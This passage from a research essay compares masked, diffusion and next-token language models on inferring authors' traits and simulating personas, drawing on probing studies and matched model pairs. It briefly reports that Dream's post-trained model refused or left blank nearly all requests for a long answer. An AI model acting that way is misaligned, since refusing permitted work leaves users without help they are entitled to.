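The two-author example left out the words next to the gap, which often determine what belongs there. In "the ___ Party lost seats at Westminster", the missing word is probably "Labour". American writers keep the British spelling in the party's name, so knowing the author's spelling habits would hardly help. BERT's training leaves about 85% of the tokens visible. If neighbouring words are usually enough to predict the missing one, BERT can reach a low loss without learning much about authors, even though so much visible text would make the author easy to infer.

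There is good evidence that BERT takes shortcuts of this kind. *PMI-Masking* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "eigenvalue", which BERT's vocabulary splits into "e", "igen", "val" and "ue". When only "igen" is masked, BERT can restore it from the other three pieces without using the rest of the sentence.

To test whether such easy gaps do harm, Levine and colleagues trained versions of BERT with smaller vocabularies, which break more words into pieces. As the average rose from 1.08 to 2.06 tokens per word, the score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 79.3 to 72.8. When training always hid all the pieces of a word together, the score fell only from 79.7 to 77.6. Smaller vocabularies also fit less text into the input, but that affected both versions, so the easy gaps probably explain most of the difference between the two drops. The researchers then hid whole stock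 phrases such as "editor in chief" together, and their models matched earlier methods in about half the training time.

None of their tests concerned authors. The step from reading comprehension to author inference is reasoning about how the training works, and a simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a writer always spells a given word the same way, and the word occurs several times in a text. If any other copy is visible, the network can copy its spelling. It needs to know about the author only when all the other copies are hidden. The table gives the share of predictions of this word for which that is true, treating every token that BERT picks as a blank:

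| Times the word occurs | Masked model, 15% hidden | Masked model, 40% hidden | Next-token or masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 16% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 6.4% | 25% |

For a masked model, the share of a repeated word's predictions made with no other copy visible is the masking rate raised to the power of the number of other copies. A word that occurs three times has two other copies, so at a 15% masking rate the share is 0.15² ≈ 2.3%. A next-token model can't see later copies, so it always predicts the first copy without seeing another. If the word occurs four times, that is one prediction in four, or 25%. Masked diffusion gives the same shares as next-token prediction because its masking rate varies. With four copies, the average of t³ over all masking rates t from 0 to 1 is 1/4.

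So light masking may reward inferring the author much less than next-token training does, while masked diffusion may reward it about equally. The calculation exaggerates the contrast, since many revealing words occur only once in a text. Next-token models can also predict some words without inferring anything about the author, such as "Lumpur" after "Kuala". But a long continuation contains many first mentions, and a heavily masked text has few nearby words to copy from, so in both cases inferring things about the author helps the network more.

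A poor result from BERT would therefore be weak evidence about masked training in general. BERT might do badly at author inference because the gaps it was trained to fill were too easy, and a diffusion model trained on the same text might do well.

*On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (2021) complicates the argument because it suggests that hiding random words is an inefficient way to teach a model what a particular task needs. In its experiments, BERT went through a second round of pretraining with different choices of which words to hide, and was then trained further on particular tasks. Some masks were cloze-like, meaning that filling the gap amounted to doing the later task. For example, if the task was to judge the sentiment of a film review, the hidden word might be "wonderful". BERT's usual random masking gave results much closer to those of masks that avoided such gaps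 than to those of cloze-like masks. Random masking could also be an inefficient way to teach a model to fill gaps that depend on the author.

BERT still does well on many tasks, so it must learn a good deal from gaps that don't resemble the task. The paper connects part of this learning to grammar, because it found that the statistical dependencies BERT learns between words are related to syntactic ones. If BERT learns grammar without being explicitly trained on it, it might also learn traits of writers from gaps that don't obviously require them.

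*Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) varied the masking rate. For a model the size of the larger BERT, hiding 40% of the tokens gave better results than hiding 15% on tests of language understanding and question answering. Even at 80%, the model kept 95% of its performance after further training on such tasks, and most of its accuracy in probes of linguistic knowledge. This fits the idea that 15% makes the task too easy, but also suggests that what a model learns doesn't change drastically with the masking rate.

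Wettig and colleagues identify two separate effects of a higher masking rate. It makes each prediction harder, because less context remains, and it gives the network more predictions to learn from in every text. At 40%, a model makes about 2.7 times as many predictions per text as at 15%. If a heavily masked model turned out to be better at inferring authors, the reason might be that it trained on more predictions. Only a comparison with equal numbers of predictions could show that the harder predictions were the reason.

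## Which existing models allow a fair comparison?

To isolate the training objective, the two models must have the same training text, network size and settings. The masked or diffusion model must also be trained from scratch. If it starts from a next-token model's weights, researchers can't tell which of its abilities it inherited. They also need access to the weights, because a chat interface doesn't let them read an author's traits from the network's activations or steer the network internally.

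Few models meet all these conditions. The table below includes Ettin, a set of small masked and next-token models from Johns Hopkins University and the company LightOn. It also includes LLaDA, iLLaDA and Dream, which are diffusion models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and two commercial diffusion models, Mercury from Inception Labs and Gemini Diffusion from Google DeepMind. A dash marks something outsiders can't check.

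| Model | Starting weights | Training data | Objective | Attention | Parameters | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | Books and Wikipedia | Masked | Bidirectional | 110M and 335M | Open weights |
| GPT-2 | None | Web pages | Next-token | Causal | 124M to 1.5B | Open weights |
| Ettin encoders | None | Up to 2T tokens, mostly web | Masked | Bidirectional | 17M to 1B | Open weights and data |
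| Ettin decoders | None | Same as the encoders | Next-token | Causal | 17M to 1B | Open weights and data |
| LLaDA 8B | None | 2.3T tokens | Masked diffusion | Bidirectional | 8B | Open weights |
| iLLaDA | None | 12T tokens | Masked diffusion | Bidirectional | 7.6B | Open weights |
| Dream 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 18T tokens, then 0.6T | Next-token, then masked diffusion | Bidirectional | 7B | Open weights |
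| DiffusionGemma | Post-trained Gemma 4 | Gemma 4's, then under 10% as many tokens | Next-token, then random-token diffusion | Bidirectional within a block, causal for earlier text | 25.2B, of which 3.8B active | Open weights |
| Mercury, Gemini Diffusion | – | – | Diffusion | – | – | Closed |

### BERT against GPT-2

BERT and GPT-2 are the best-known masked and next-token models, but comparing them isn't a fair test because they were trained on different kinds of text. Researchers have often compared them, even on personality. BERT learned from books and English Wikipedia, while GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with Wikipedia left out. Novels contain plenty of characters, but Wikipedia's editors try to keep their own personalities out of their writing, and most people who write on the web don't. GPT-2 could therefore be better at personas even if the training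 objective made no difference.

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in earlier work generally. The models compared differed in size, architecture, training recipe and data. A few studies controlled for these differences, but only with very little text.

### The Ettin pairs

Weller and colleagues built Ettin to remove those differences. At each of six sizes (17, 32, 68, 150 and 400 million parameters, and 1 billion), they trained one masked model (an "encoder") and one next-token model (a "decoder"). The two models in a pair have the same number and size of layers, the same training data and the same training recipe. They differ only in objective and attention. The researchers trained the five smaller pairs on 2 trillion tokens, but had only enough computing power to train the largest pair on about 667 billion.

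The data suits a study of personas. In the first and longest phase of training, about 70% of it came from general web crawls and another 4.7%, or 80 billion tokens, came from Reddit, where people write as themselves and argue with each other. Weller and colleagues released all of the data, along with 236 checkpoints from each model's training. Researchers could use these to test when each model begins to infer who is writing, and whether the masked model does so later.

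The training recipe might have favoured the masked models, since it copies that of ModernBERT, an improved successor to BERT. This is less of a worry because both models in each pair are strong for their kind. The largest Ettin decoder averaged 59.0 on ten standard tasks, against 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 88.9 on a set of language-understanding tests, against 88.4 for ModernBERT.

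Even so, the encoders made fewer predictions from the same data. They predicted only the hidden tokens, which made up 30% of the text for most of training and 15% for the last 50 billion tokens. Over 2 trillion tokens, an encoder made about 0.6 trillion predictions, while a decoder made nearly 2 trillion. This difference alone could make the encoder worse at inferring authors.

Weller and colleagues found that encoders were better at classification and search, while decoders were better at generating text. At 400 million parameters, the encoder scored 91.3% at judging whether one sentence implies another, and the decoder scored 88.2%. On the ten standard tasks, the 1-billion-parameter encoder averaged 50.7 and the matching decoder averaged 59.0.

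To generate text with an encoder, the researchers put three blanks at the end of the input, had the model fill the first one, and repeated this for each new token. An encoder almost never meets such inputs in training, so a low score may reflect the procedure more than what the model has learned. The gap between encoders and decoders also varies a lot between tasks. On trivia questions, the 1-billion-parameter decoder scored 29.3 and the encoder 7.6, but on school science questions the 400-million-parameter encoder was slightly ahead, 35.6 to 33.6.

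Ettin is therefore much better suited to testing author inference than role-play. Researchers can test what an encoder has inferred about a writer by having it fill a single gap or by examining its activations, but to make it play a character they would have to use a method it was not trained for.

### A switch of objective

Weller and colleagues also took the finished models and trained them further on the opposite objective. For all but the largest pair this lasted 50 billion tokens, or 2.5% of the original training. The results for the 400-million models were:

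| Training | Sentence implication | Search | Ten standard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked only | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Next-token, then masked | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| Next-token only | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Masked, then next-token | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 |

After switching to masked training, the decoder made up about two thirds of its deficit in search but none of its deficit in judging implication. The encoder gained less than one point on the standard tasks after its switch and stayed four points behind the decoder. So a model's first objective can have effects that a short period of training on another objective doesn't remove.

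By contrast, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) found that next-token training followed by masked training beat masked training alone in nearly all cases. But they used only 100 billion tokens, and Weller and colleagues suspect that a model learns faster with next-token training when there is little text, because it has to predict every token. If so, a small experiment on personas could give the opposite result to a large one.

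### Pronouns in the Ettin models

Weller and colleagues' case study on gender bias is the closest thing in the Ettin work to a persona test. It uses a subset of WinoGender, a collection of short sentences about people in various occupations. The subset has equal numbers of stereotypically male and female pronouns. Each model chose a male, female or neutral pronoun. The encoders filled in a blank, while for the decoders the researchers compared versions of the sentence with different pronouns and took the one to which the model gave the highest probability. In principle these methods agree, since the version with the most probable pronoun is also the most probable sentence.

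The encoders chose neutral pronouns much more often than the decoders did. Weller and colleagues attribute this difference to the masked objective because the data were the same, which goes slightly too far, since attention also differed. Both kinds of model leaned towards male pronouns, the decoders slightly more so, and female pronouns became more common as the models grew.

They also ran the standard WinoGender task, in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to and guessing gives 50%. The accuracies on the same subset, with standard errors of about 3 points, were:

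| Size | Encoder | Decoder | Encoder after next-token training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 50.0% | 49.2% | 49.6% |
| 150M | 57.5% | 52.9% | 52.1% |
| 400M | 69.2% | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| 1B | 65.8% | 52.1% | 54.2% |

The larger encoders were much better than the decoders at keeping track of who is who, which a model also needs for a story with several characters. But they lost nearly all of that advantage after a short period of next-token training, whereas on the other tasks much of the first objective's effect survived. We can't predict from either result whether a persona would survive a switch in training objective, so someone would have to test it directly.

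The pronoun results show that, with the data held fixed, the training objective and attention together can change how a model treats the people in a text. But they concern people described in a sentence or two, not the person who wrote the text.

### Diffusion models trained from scratch

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and writing in several languages. Researchers often compare it with Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has a similar network but learned from 15 trillion tokens of different text. On a test of knowledge in Chinese, LLaDA's base model scored 69.9 and Llama's 50.7. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, LLaDA's scored 74.4 and Llama's 80.6. Nie and colleagues suspect that differences in the data explain both results, which seems right, since diffusion itself should not make a model better at Chinese. Any difference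 in how the two models simulate personas could also come from the data.

The LLaDA paper also contains a much fairer pair. Nie and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a next-token model, each with about 1.5 billion parameters, using the same architecture, data and settings. They lacked the resources to do this at 8 billion, so they compared their 8-billion diffusion model with a 7-billion next-token model that had a slightly different shape but was trained on the same data. Overall, diffusion performed about as well as next-token prediction on six standard tasks, such as school mathematics and general knowledge. None of these tasks tests personas, but the 1.5-billion pair is the kind of comparison needed to answer the question, because both models can generate long texts.

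In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) describe iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA that they trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. Its base model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, against 51.1 for LLaDA and 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token model from Alibaba. Given these scores, if iLLaDA's base model were clearly worse than Qwen's at playing characters, it would be hard to explain that by general weakness. Differences in training data could still explain it, and the researchers say that they offer no fully matched comparison with next-token models.

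After post-training, Qwen2.5 leads iLLaDA by 77.1 to 67.1 on a slightly different set of benchmarks. The iLLaDA researchers think this is largely because Qwen's post-training included reinforcement learning and theirs didn't. LLaDA's post-training hid tokens only in the replies, but iLLaDA's also hid them in the user's messages, so iLLaDA learned to write both sides of a conversation. Either difference could affect how a model plays the Assistant, which is another reason to compare base models.

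### Diffusion models that began as next-token models

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many developers start from another model's finished weights, which is called a warm start. Dream 7B started from Qwen2.5 7B, which had trained on 18 trillion tokens by next-token prediction. Its developers then trained it on 0.6 trillion tokens with a diffusion objective, about 3% as much. That's close to the 2.5% in the Ettin experiment, where a good part of the first objective's effect remained after the switch.

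Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled diffusion models up to 100 billion parameters. Unlike the original LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0-mini started from a next-token model called Ling-mini-2.0, according to Guo and Tan (2026) in *Lost in Diffusion*. *Lost in Diffusion* also reports that only post-trained versions of LLaDA2.0 are public, so its base model can't be tested.

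Guo and Tan's own study, which is about false answers, shows how hard it is to interpret comparisons of this kind. They tested two pairs of base models on 5,000 factual questions and counted how often an answer was wrong when a model gave one:

| Pair | Diffusion model | Next-token model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B and Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 85.9% | 9.2 points |
| Dream 7B and Qwen2.5 7B | 92.5% | 89.1% | 3.5 points |

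Both diffusion models did worse than their partners, but the gap was much smaller for Dream, which had started from Qwen's weights. Most of LLaDA's deficit may come from its different training data. Or diffusion training may be worse for learning facts, and Dream may have lost little because it inherited them from Qwen. If a persona test on these two pairs gave the same pattern, researchers would again be unable to tell whether the training data or the training method was responsible.

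### DiffusionGemma's inheritance

Google DeepMind warm-started DiffusionGemma from the final released version of Gemma 4 26B, which had already been through next-token pretraining and post-training. Gemma 4's Assistant was therefore complete before any diffusion training began. The conversion used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's training. Google DeepMind says it did this to save the cost of pretraining and to inherit Gemma 4's capabilities.

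In the first stage of the conversion, the model learned to restore 256-token blocks that had been filled with random tokens. It couldn't do this at all beforehand, but it gave good answers after a moderate amount of training, at least when it didn't have to reason at length first. This quick progress suggests that the model was mostly learning a new way to use knowledge it already had. The second stage was reinforcement learning on data adapted from Gemma 4's own. Its aims included making the model helpful and getting it to finish a block in fewer steps.

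So if DiffusionGemma plays a ship's captain well, it probably inherited that ability from Gemma 4. This means we can't use it to test whether next-token training is needed to form a persona. But it is unusually convenient for testing whether a persona survives a change of generation method, because the same weights can write either by diffusion or from left to right. On a test of graduate-level science, for example, Gemma 4 scored 82.3, while DiffusionGemma scored 79.8 when writing from left to right and 73.2 when writing by diffusion. If we measured persona instead, the difference between the first two scores would show how the conversion affected the character, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of the generation method.

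Two things complicate this comparison. The second training stage made DiffusionGemma's output nearly half as long, and a researcher testing style could mistake the shorter output for a change of personality. Google DeepMind's public toolkit for further training also adds a next-token loss to the diffusion loss, so a researcher who used it to teach the model a new persona would be teaching that persona partly by next-token prediction.

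Mercury and Gemini Diffusion are even less useful because they are available only through their developers' services. A researcher could ask them to play a character and judge the replies, but couldn't rule out a warm start or examine the model before post-training without the weights or the training data.

### Text written by other models

A diffusion model trained from scratch can still learn from next-token models by training on text they generated. LLaDA's post-training used 4.5 million pairs of requests and replies. Developers often use an existing chatbot to generate some of the replies in such data, and Nie and colleagues say they prepared their data the way developers of existing language models do. If chatbots generated some of LLaDA's replies, its manner as an assistant is partly copied from theirs.

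Pretraining data can have the same problem, because people have posted a great deal of chatbot text online since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and a recent web crawl will contain some of it. Next-token models also affected the selection of LLaDA's pretraining data, since language models helped to filter out poor pages and small next-token models guided the mix of sources. This effect of selection is probably minor, because people still wrote most of the pages that passed the filter.

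How much this matters depends on the persona. A diffusion model that sounds like ChatGPT may have been trained on many of ChatGPT's replies, which are all in much the same voice. Copying one consistent voice is an easy form of persona simulation, so it tells us little about whether diffusion training on the varied writing of millions of people could produce a range of believable characters. The problem is smaller for a persona such as a 2009 gardening forum poster, because people wrote those posts before ChatGPT existed. Tests of author inference can avoid most of the problem by using base models and texts from before 2022.

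BERT and GPT-2 have other faults, but their training data can't contain chatbot replies because both models came out before any of these chatbots. The Ettin data is public, so researchers can search it for such replies. It includes a collection of instructions with answers, which made up 1% of the first training phase and 5.4% of the last, so even the Ettin base models have had some training in answering requests. Both models in a pair were trained on the same collection, so it can't easily explain a difference between them, though it could make both seem more like assistants than raw web text would.

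Guo and Tan's results show that post-training can strongly shape a model's manner. When they asked about medicines and species that don't exist, LLaDA2.0-mini declined 1,215 times, and 564 of those replies contained the same stock phrase, "As of now, there is no". Ling-mini-2.0, the model it started from, declined 395 times and used no stock phrase more than 100 times. Dream's post-trained version refused or left blank nearly all requests for a long answer. The examples that the developers chose are a more likely cause of this stiff, evasive manner than diffusion is, but someone who saw only the post-trained versions might conclude that diffusion produces such characters.

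### Left-to-right writing in LLaDA

LLaDA was trained to predict tokens in every order, but Guo and Tan examined its half-finished texts and found that it writes almost entirely from left to right, with reversals of one or two tokens. When asked about the mountains of the Teton Range, LLaDA wrote the opening sentence first and then extended it. Dream also wrote an opening, but it placed the word "Park" further on while the words in between were still blank, and later added "canyons" and "Tetons" in separate places.

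Guo and Tan attribute the difference between LLaDA and Dream mainly to the sampler. At each step, LLaDA's sampler must fill a fixed number of blanks, and it picks the tokens the model is most confident about, which are usually the ones right after the existing text. Dream's sampler has no fixed quota and accepts a token wherever the model is certain enough. Guo and Tan give example texts but don't measure how often out-of-order writing occurs, so it's unclear how general the pattern is.

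Part of the left-to-right order in LLaDA's post-trained version is deliberate. Its post-training examples were padded with many end-of-text tokens. When the sampler could fill whichever blanks the model was most confident about, the model produced far too many of these tokens and solved only 12.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Nie and colleagues therefore had the model write in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, which raised the score to 73.8%.

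This order matters for role-play but not for tests of author inference, which depend on what the network learned in training. If LLaDA keeps up a character well, a defender of janus's view could reply that it still wrote the character nearly from beginning to end, much as a next-token model would. Dream's freer order would answer that objection, but Dream was built from Qwen, a next-token model. Neither model combines a freer order with training that never used next-token prediction.

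One way around this problem is to change the sampler. When Nie and colleagues had the post-trained LLaDA fill its blanks in random order, it still solved 72.0% of the mathematics problems. A researcher could have it play the same character while generating text in blocks and in random order, then compare the results. Random order lowered the base model's score more, from 64.7% to 52.3%, so any such test would need to distinguish a loss of character from a general loss of quality.

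A fair comparison may take some care, because diffusion models have their own ways of going wrong. Guo and Tan examined 200 faulty outputs from the LLaDA and Dream base models and found that 58% of Dream's and 38% of LLaDA's jumped to an unrelated subject. One answer about the common name of a mushroom continued with how to find the area of a triangle. In the middle of a role-play, such a jump would look as if the model had dropped the character, even if the sampler had caused it by accepting a stray token too early.

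## Do models trained without next-token prediction infer who wrote a text?

Author inference is the easiest of the three behaviours to test in a masked model, because the model only has to read. But the claim that a model infers a trait of the author can mean three things. The trait may be decodable, so that someone could work out the writer's age, for example, from the model's activations. The model may use the trait, so that it would fill a gap differently if its activations indicated an older writer. Or the model may be able to state the trait when asked.

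A network can encode information about a writer without using it to predict missing words. For example, it might encode that a reviewer is over 45 and still fill every gap as it would for a teenager. Persona simulation requires the network to use such information, but nearly all the evidence on masked models is about whether the information can be decoded from them.

### How a probe works

Researchers test decodability with a probe, a small classifier that they train on another model's activations. To probe for age, they collect texts by writers of known age, run each text through the finished model and save the activations at one layer. Averaging these over all the tokens gives one list of numbers, h, for each text. The probe then learns to predict age from h, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The simplest kind computes

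P(writer is over 45 | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are the numbers the probe learns and σ turns any number into a probability. If the probe does well on texts it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about age.

Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, found that averaging over tokens generally worked best for predicting traits such as empathy and distress. They also tested models that keep a separate internal state for each user. That state was rarely the best predictor by itself, but adding it to the other predictors helped.

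*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) repeats two warnings from a review by Belinkov (2022). High probe accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the trait, and without baselines we can't distinguish what the model has encoded from what the probe has learned.

### Age and gender in masked models

The main early study, *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), probed RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two improved successors to BERT that also learn by restoring hidden tokens. It included the third version of DeBERTa, which instead learns to judge whether each token is original or a replacement.

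The texts came from two collections. One has reviews from the site Trustpilot, about 5,300 each for age and gender, both reported by the reviewers themselves. The researchers counted people under 35 as young and people over 45 as old, and left out everyone in between. The other collection, RtGender, has posts labelled by the writer's gender from four sources: Reddit, the fitness site Fitocracy, the Facebook pages of public figures, and the Facebook pages of members of the US Congress. The researchers sampled 20,000 posts from each source.

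Lauscher and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier. For gender, the probe of the larger RoBERTa scored 80.68% on public figures' posts but only 57.32% on posts by members of Congress. They attribute the gap to formal writing, which reveals less about the writer. Subject matter may also contribute, since an actress and a footballer post about different things, while members of Congress of either sex post about bills. If the same public figures appeared in both the training and the test posts, the probe could also have learned to recognise individuals.

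Because a flexible probe might do the inference itself, the researchers added a second measure. They trained the probe on a small portion of the data, tested it on the next portion, trained it on a larger one, and so on. The total

code length = t₁ + the sum of the probe's losses on each next portion

is low if the probe needs few examples to learn the trait. Here t₁ is the number of examples in the first portion, which cost one bit each because the probe has to guess between two labels. Both measures gave consistent trends, so the results don't seem to depend on the type of probe.

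None of the networks they probed was untrained, so we don't know what a probe would score from the bare words. The nearest thing to a baseline is a series of RoBERTa-like models trained on different amounts of text. This table gives the average F1 gain over the next smaller amount, across the data sets:

| Words of pretraining text | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | – |
| 10 million | +2.61 |
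| 100 million | +1.98 |
| 1 billion | +0.30 |
| 30 billion | +8.56 |

The gains add up to about 13 points, so the models learn something about writers from pretraining. Lauscher and colleagues conclude that learning this takes much more text than learning grammar. But the smaller models were trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, while the 30-billion-word model, the original RoBERTa, was also trained on news and web pages. The large final gain could come from the kind of text rather than the amount. That would fit the view that personas come from varied human writing, though nobody designed this series of models to test it.

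Information about the writer is also spread across the network's layers. Later layers tended to give better scores, but layers differed much less than they did on a control task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. In one DeBERTa model, early layers often did better. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on practical tasks never helped and sometimes removed information about the writer, mostly from the last 5 to 10 of its 24 layers. A researcher who probes only the last layer of a fine-tuned model could therefore underestimate what the model learned in pretraining.

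*SocioProbe*, by Lauscher and colleagues, includes one weak test of whether the pretraining objective matters. The third version of DeBERTa was much better than RoBERTa at the grammar task but no better at revealing the writer's age or gender. This suggests that changing the objective can improve a model's handling of grammar without making it reveal more about the author, but the versions of DeBERTa differ in other respects too. The study includes no next-token model and leaves the effect of the pretraining objective to future work.

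### Topics as a stand-in for authors

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) compared next-token and masked models directly in *Deep de Finetti*, but they probed for a document's topics instead of its author. They started from a standard topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), in which each document has a hidden mixture of topics, θ, such as 70% war and 30% politics. To produce each word, LDA draws a topic from θ and then a word from that topic's vocabulary. LDA ignores word order, so shuffling a document's words doesn't change its probability. Statisticians call such data exchangeable.

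A theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that the best possible next-word prediction for exchangeable data has the form

P(next word | words so far) = ∫ P(next word | θ) · P(θ | words so far) dθ

A perfect predictor thus acts as if it inferred which topic mixtures are plausible and averaged their predictions. The earlier two-author example uses the same reasoning, with types of author in place of topic mixtures.

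Zhang and colleagues first trained small models from scratch on artificial documents, so that they knew the true θ. There were 10,000 documents of 100 words each, with five topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A next-token model and a BERT of similar size learned from the same data, and a probe then tried to recover θ from each. For comparison, the researchers also fitted LDA itself and trained a plain table of word vectors together with its probe. The scores show how often each method picked out the document's main topic:

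| Mixing of topics | Next-token model | BERT | LDA | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (α = 0.5) | 82.8% | 83.6% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Medium (α = 0.8) | 75.5% | 51.5% | 82.6% | 80.9% |
| High (α = 1) | 70.5% | 46.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

When one topic tended to dominate, the two objectives did equally well. When documents mixed their topics more evenly, BERT fell far behind.

The word vectors beat both language models, although they involve no language modelling. A probe can therefore recover topics mostly by itself, as long as it can tell which words are present. To check whether this explained the language models' scores, Zhang and colleagues generated five sets of documents from five different topic models and tested every language model on every set. The next-token models did well only on the kind of documents they had trained on, which suggests that they had learned those topics.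 BERT had a smaller advantage on documents like those it had trained on, so more of its score probably came from the probe.

Zhang and colleagues attribute BERT's weakness to its training loss. A next-token model revises its estimate of θ after every word, while BERT predicts all the hidden words in a document from one estimate, P(θ | visible words), which they call less expressive. It's not clear that this is enough to explain the weakness. With most of a document visible, that one estimate should be close to the one the probe tests for, and every prediction still depends on it. The number of predictions may matter more. If BERT hid the usual 15% of words, it made about 15 predictions per document, against about 100 for the next-token model. We can rule out the explanation that nearby words made the hidden words too easy to predict, because in these documents a word's neighbours are no more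 informative than any other words.

Nobody has tried a diffusion model on these documents, but the theory suggests it would recover topics about as well as a next-token model, apart from differences in how easily the two networks learn. The next-token and masked diffusion losses were equal in the two-author example, and they should be equal here too, because word order carries no information in these documents either. If a diffusion model did as badly as BERT instead, the likely cause would be attention or some other feature of the network.

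For natural text, Zhang and colleagues used finished models and took the topics that LDA found as the right answers. They tested about 18,000 informal newsgroup posts and a collection of Wikipedia articles. With 20 topics, the scores were:

| Model | Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| GPT-2 (774M) | 62.4% | 88.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 62.6% | 87.3% |
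| BERT (110M) | 56.3% | 84.9% |
| BERT (336M) | 55.2% | 85.4% |
| GPT-2, untrained | 27.3% | 58.1% |

A probe on the untrained network reached 58.1% on Wikipedia, compared with 5% for random guessing, because different words produce different activations even when the weights are random. Probe results from trained models therefore need to be compared with this baseline as well as with chance.

BERT did much better than this baseline and somewhat worse than GPT-2. The difference in their training text seems to matter. The smallest GPT-2 leads the smaller BERT by 5.1 points on newsgroup posts, which resemble GPT-2's web pages more than they resemble BERT's training text. On Wikipedia, which BERT trained on and GPT-2 didn't, the lead shrinks to 1.8 points. Some of the difference may still come from the training objective, since GPT-2 stays ahead even on Wikipedia.

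### From topics to authors

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their analysis would extend most naturally to traits that depend little on word order, such as who wrote the document. An author's identity, like a topic mixture, stays the same throughout a document and affects words everywhere in it.

*What Should Embeddings Embed?*, a follow-up by Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), provides a closer analogy. In one experiment, a small next-token model was given a series of points from one hidden rectangle out of 784 possible ones, which is a bit like being given sentences by one of 784 possible authors. A probe identified the right rectangle 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. When the rectangles had uneven widths, the scores fell to 66% and 88.5%.

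In another experiment, a hidden state that changed from token to token determined what came next. A probe on the network's activations recovered the probabilities of the next hidden state with about 91% accuracy, but reached only about 60% on a related quantity that the network didn't need for its prediction. This is some evidence that the information we can decode from a predictor is often information its predictions require. However, all of these models were autoregressive. A journal version by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) adds topic mixtures in natural text.

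Inferring a real author is harder than inferring a topic for two reasons. First, a text's most conspicuous words reveal its topic, which is why word vectors alone did so well, but a writer's age or temperament leaves fainter traces that a change of subject can hide. Second, word order matters for inferring beliefs. "Doctors lie and politicians don't" and "Politicians lie and doctors don't" contain the same words but suggest different writers. The topic results therefore make it plausible that masked models represent some stable facts about a writer, but they don't show whether models trained on the two objectives would differ in how well they infer authors, or by how much.

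The next step is to run *SocioProbe*'s tests on both models in each Ettin pair, which were trained on the same data. Weller and colleagues tested the pairs on pronouns but not on whether they infer who wrote a text.

### Why authorship classifiers don't show use

Many programs that recognise authors start from a masked model, and some do it well. Researchers build these programs by training the model further on pairs of texts labelled as having the same author or different ones, so any skill at telling authors apart may come from the labels. The programs' success therefore shows at most that the pretrained network kept enough detail about the text for further training to pick out the author, not that masked models simulate authors.

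Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, show that the authorship information that can be decoded from a model's activations can differ greatly from what the model uses. They trained several classifiers from the same masked model, ModernBERT, on scholarly papers. Given a passage, each classifier had to find another by the same team of authors among passages from the same field. The classifiers differed in how they compared passages. One averaged each passage's activations and compared the averages. Another matched every token in one passage with the most similar token in the other and added up the similarities.

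The averaging classifier ranked the right passage among its top 20 candidates 12.1% of the time, and the token-matching classifier did so 48.5% of the time. But when the researchers probed both for features of style, such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of "the", the results were almost identical at every layer. For average word length, the probes explained about 58% of the variation in each. A model never trained on authorship gave nearly the same figures. All of these networks contained the same information about style, but the classifiers differed in how well they could use it.

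Kulumba and colleagues then used activation patching to test directly which layers the classifiers relied on. While the network processed a passage by the wrong authors, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from the passage by the right authors. If the classifier then scored the patched passage higher than the original wrong one, that layer carried information the classifier used. This information was present by layer 10 of 23 for the averaging classifier, but only by layer 16 for the token-matching one. They tested only 148 sets of passages, but the gap of about six layers was consistent.

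This shows that the networks use the information, but only to compare authors, a task they learned from labels. It doesn't show whether ModernBERT uses the same information to fill a gap. To find out, researchers would have to patch the original masked model and see whether its predictions for hidden words changed, much as Andreas did with his toy next-token model. The nearest test of masked predictions that Lauscher and colleagues mention, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), compared the words that models put into gaps with the words that people from various social groups chose. Such a test can show which group's word choices a model's predictions most resemble by default, but not whether those predictions change depending on who wrote the text.

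The same caution applies to next-token models. *It's How You Ask* (2026) probed a small Llama model for two signs of gender. The probe was 98.8% accurate at telling whether a text had language features associated with men or with women, but only 71.7% accurate at telling the gender of the name at the end. The paper suggests that names therefore contribute less to what the model does next. That may be true, but the probe scores can't establish it, because how easily a probe detects a feature in the activations doesn't determine how much that feature affects the output.

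In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on numerical representations of Reddit comments. The classifiers detected sensitive attributes of the users at better than chance levels, though results varied a lot between communities. Agarwalla and Sayer similarly infer that larger language models may have a greater capacity to do this. That is a reasonable guess, but they tested only what a trained classifier can detect from the comments.

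### Models that can state the answer

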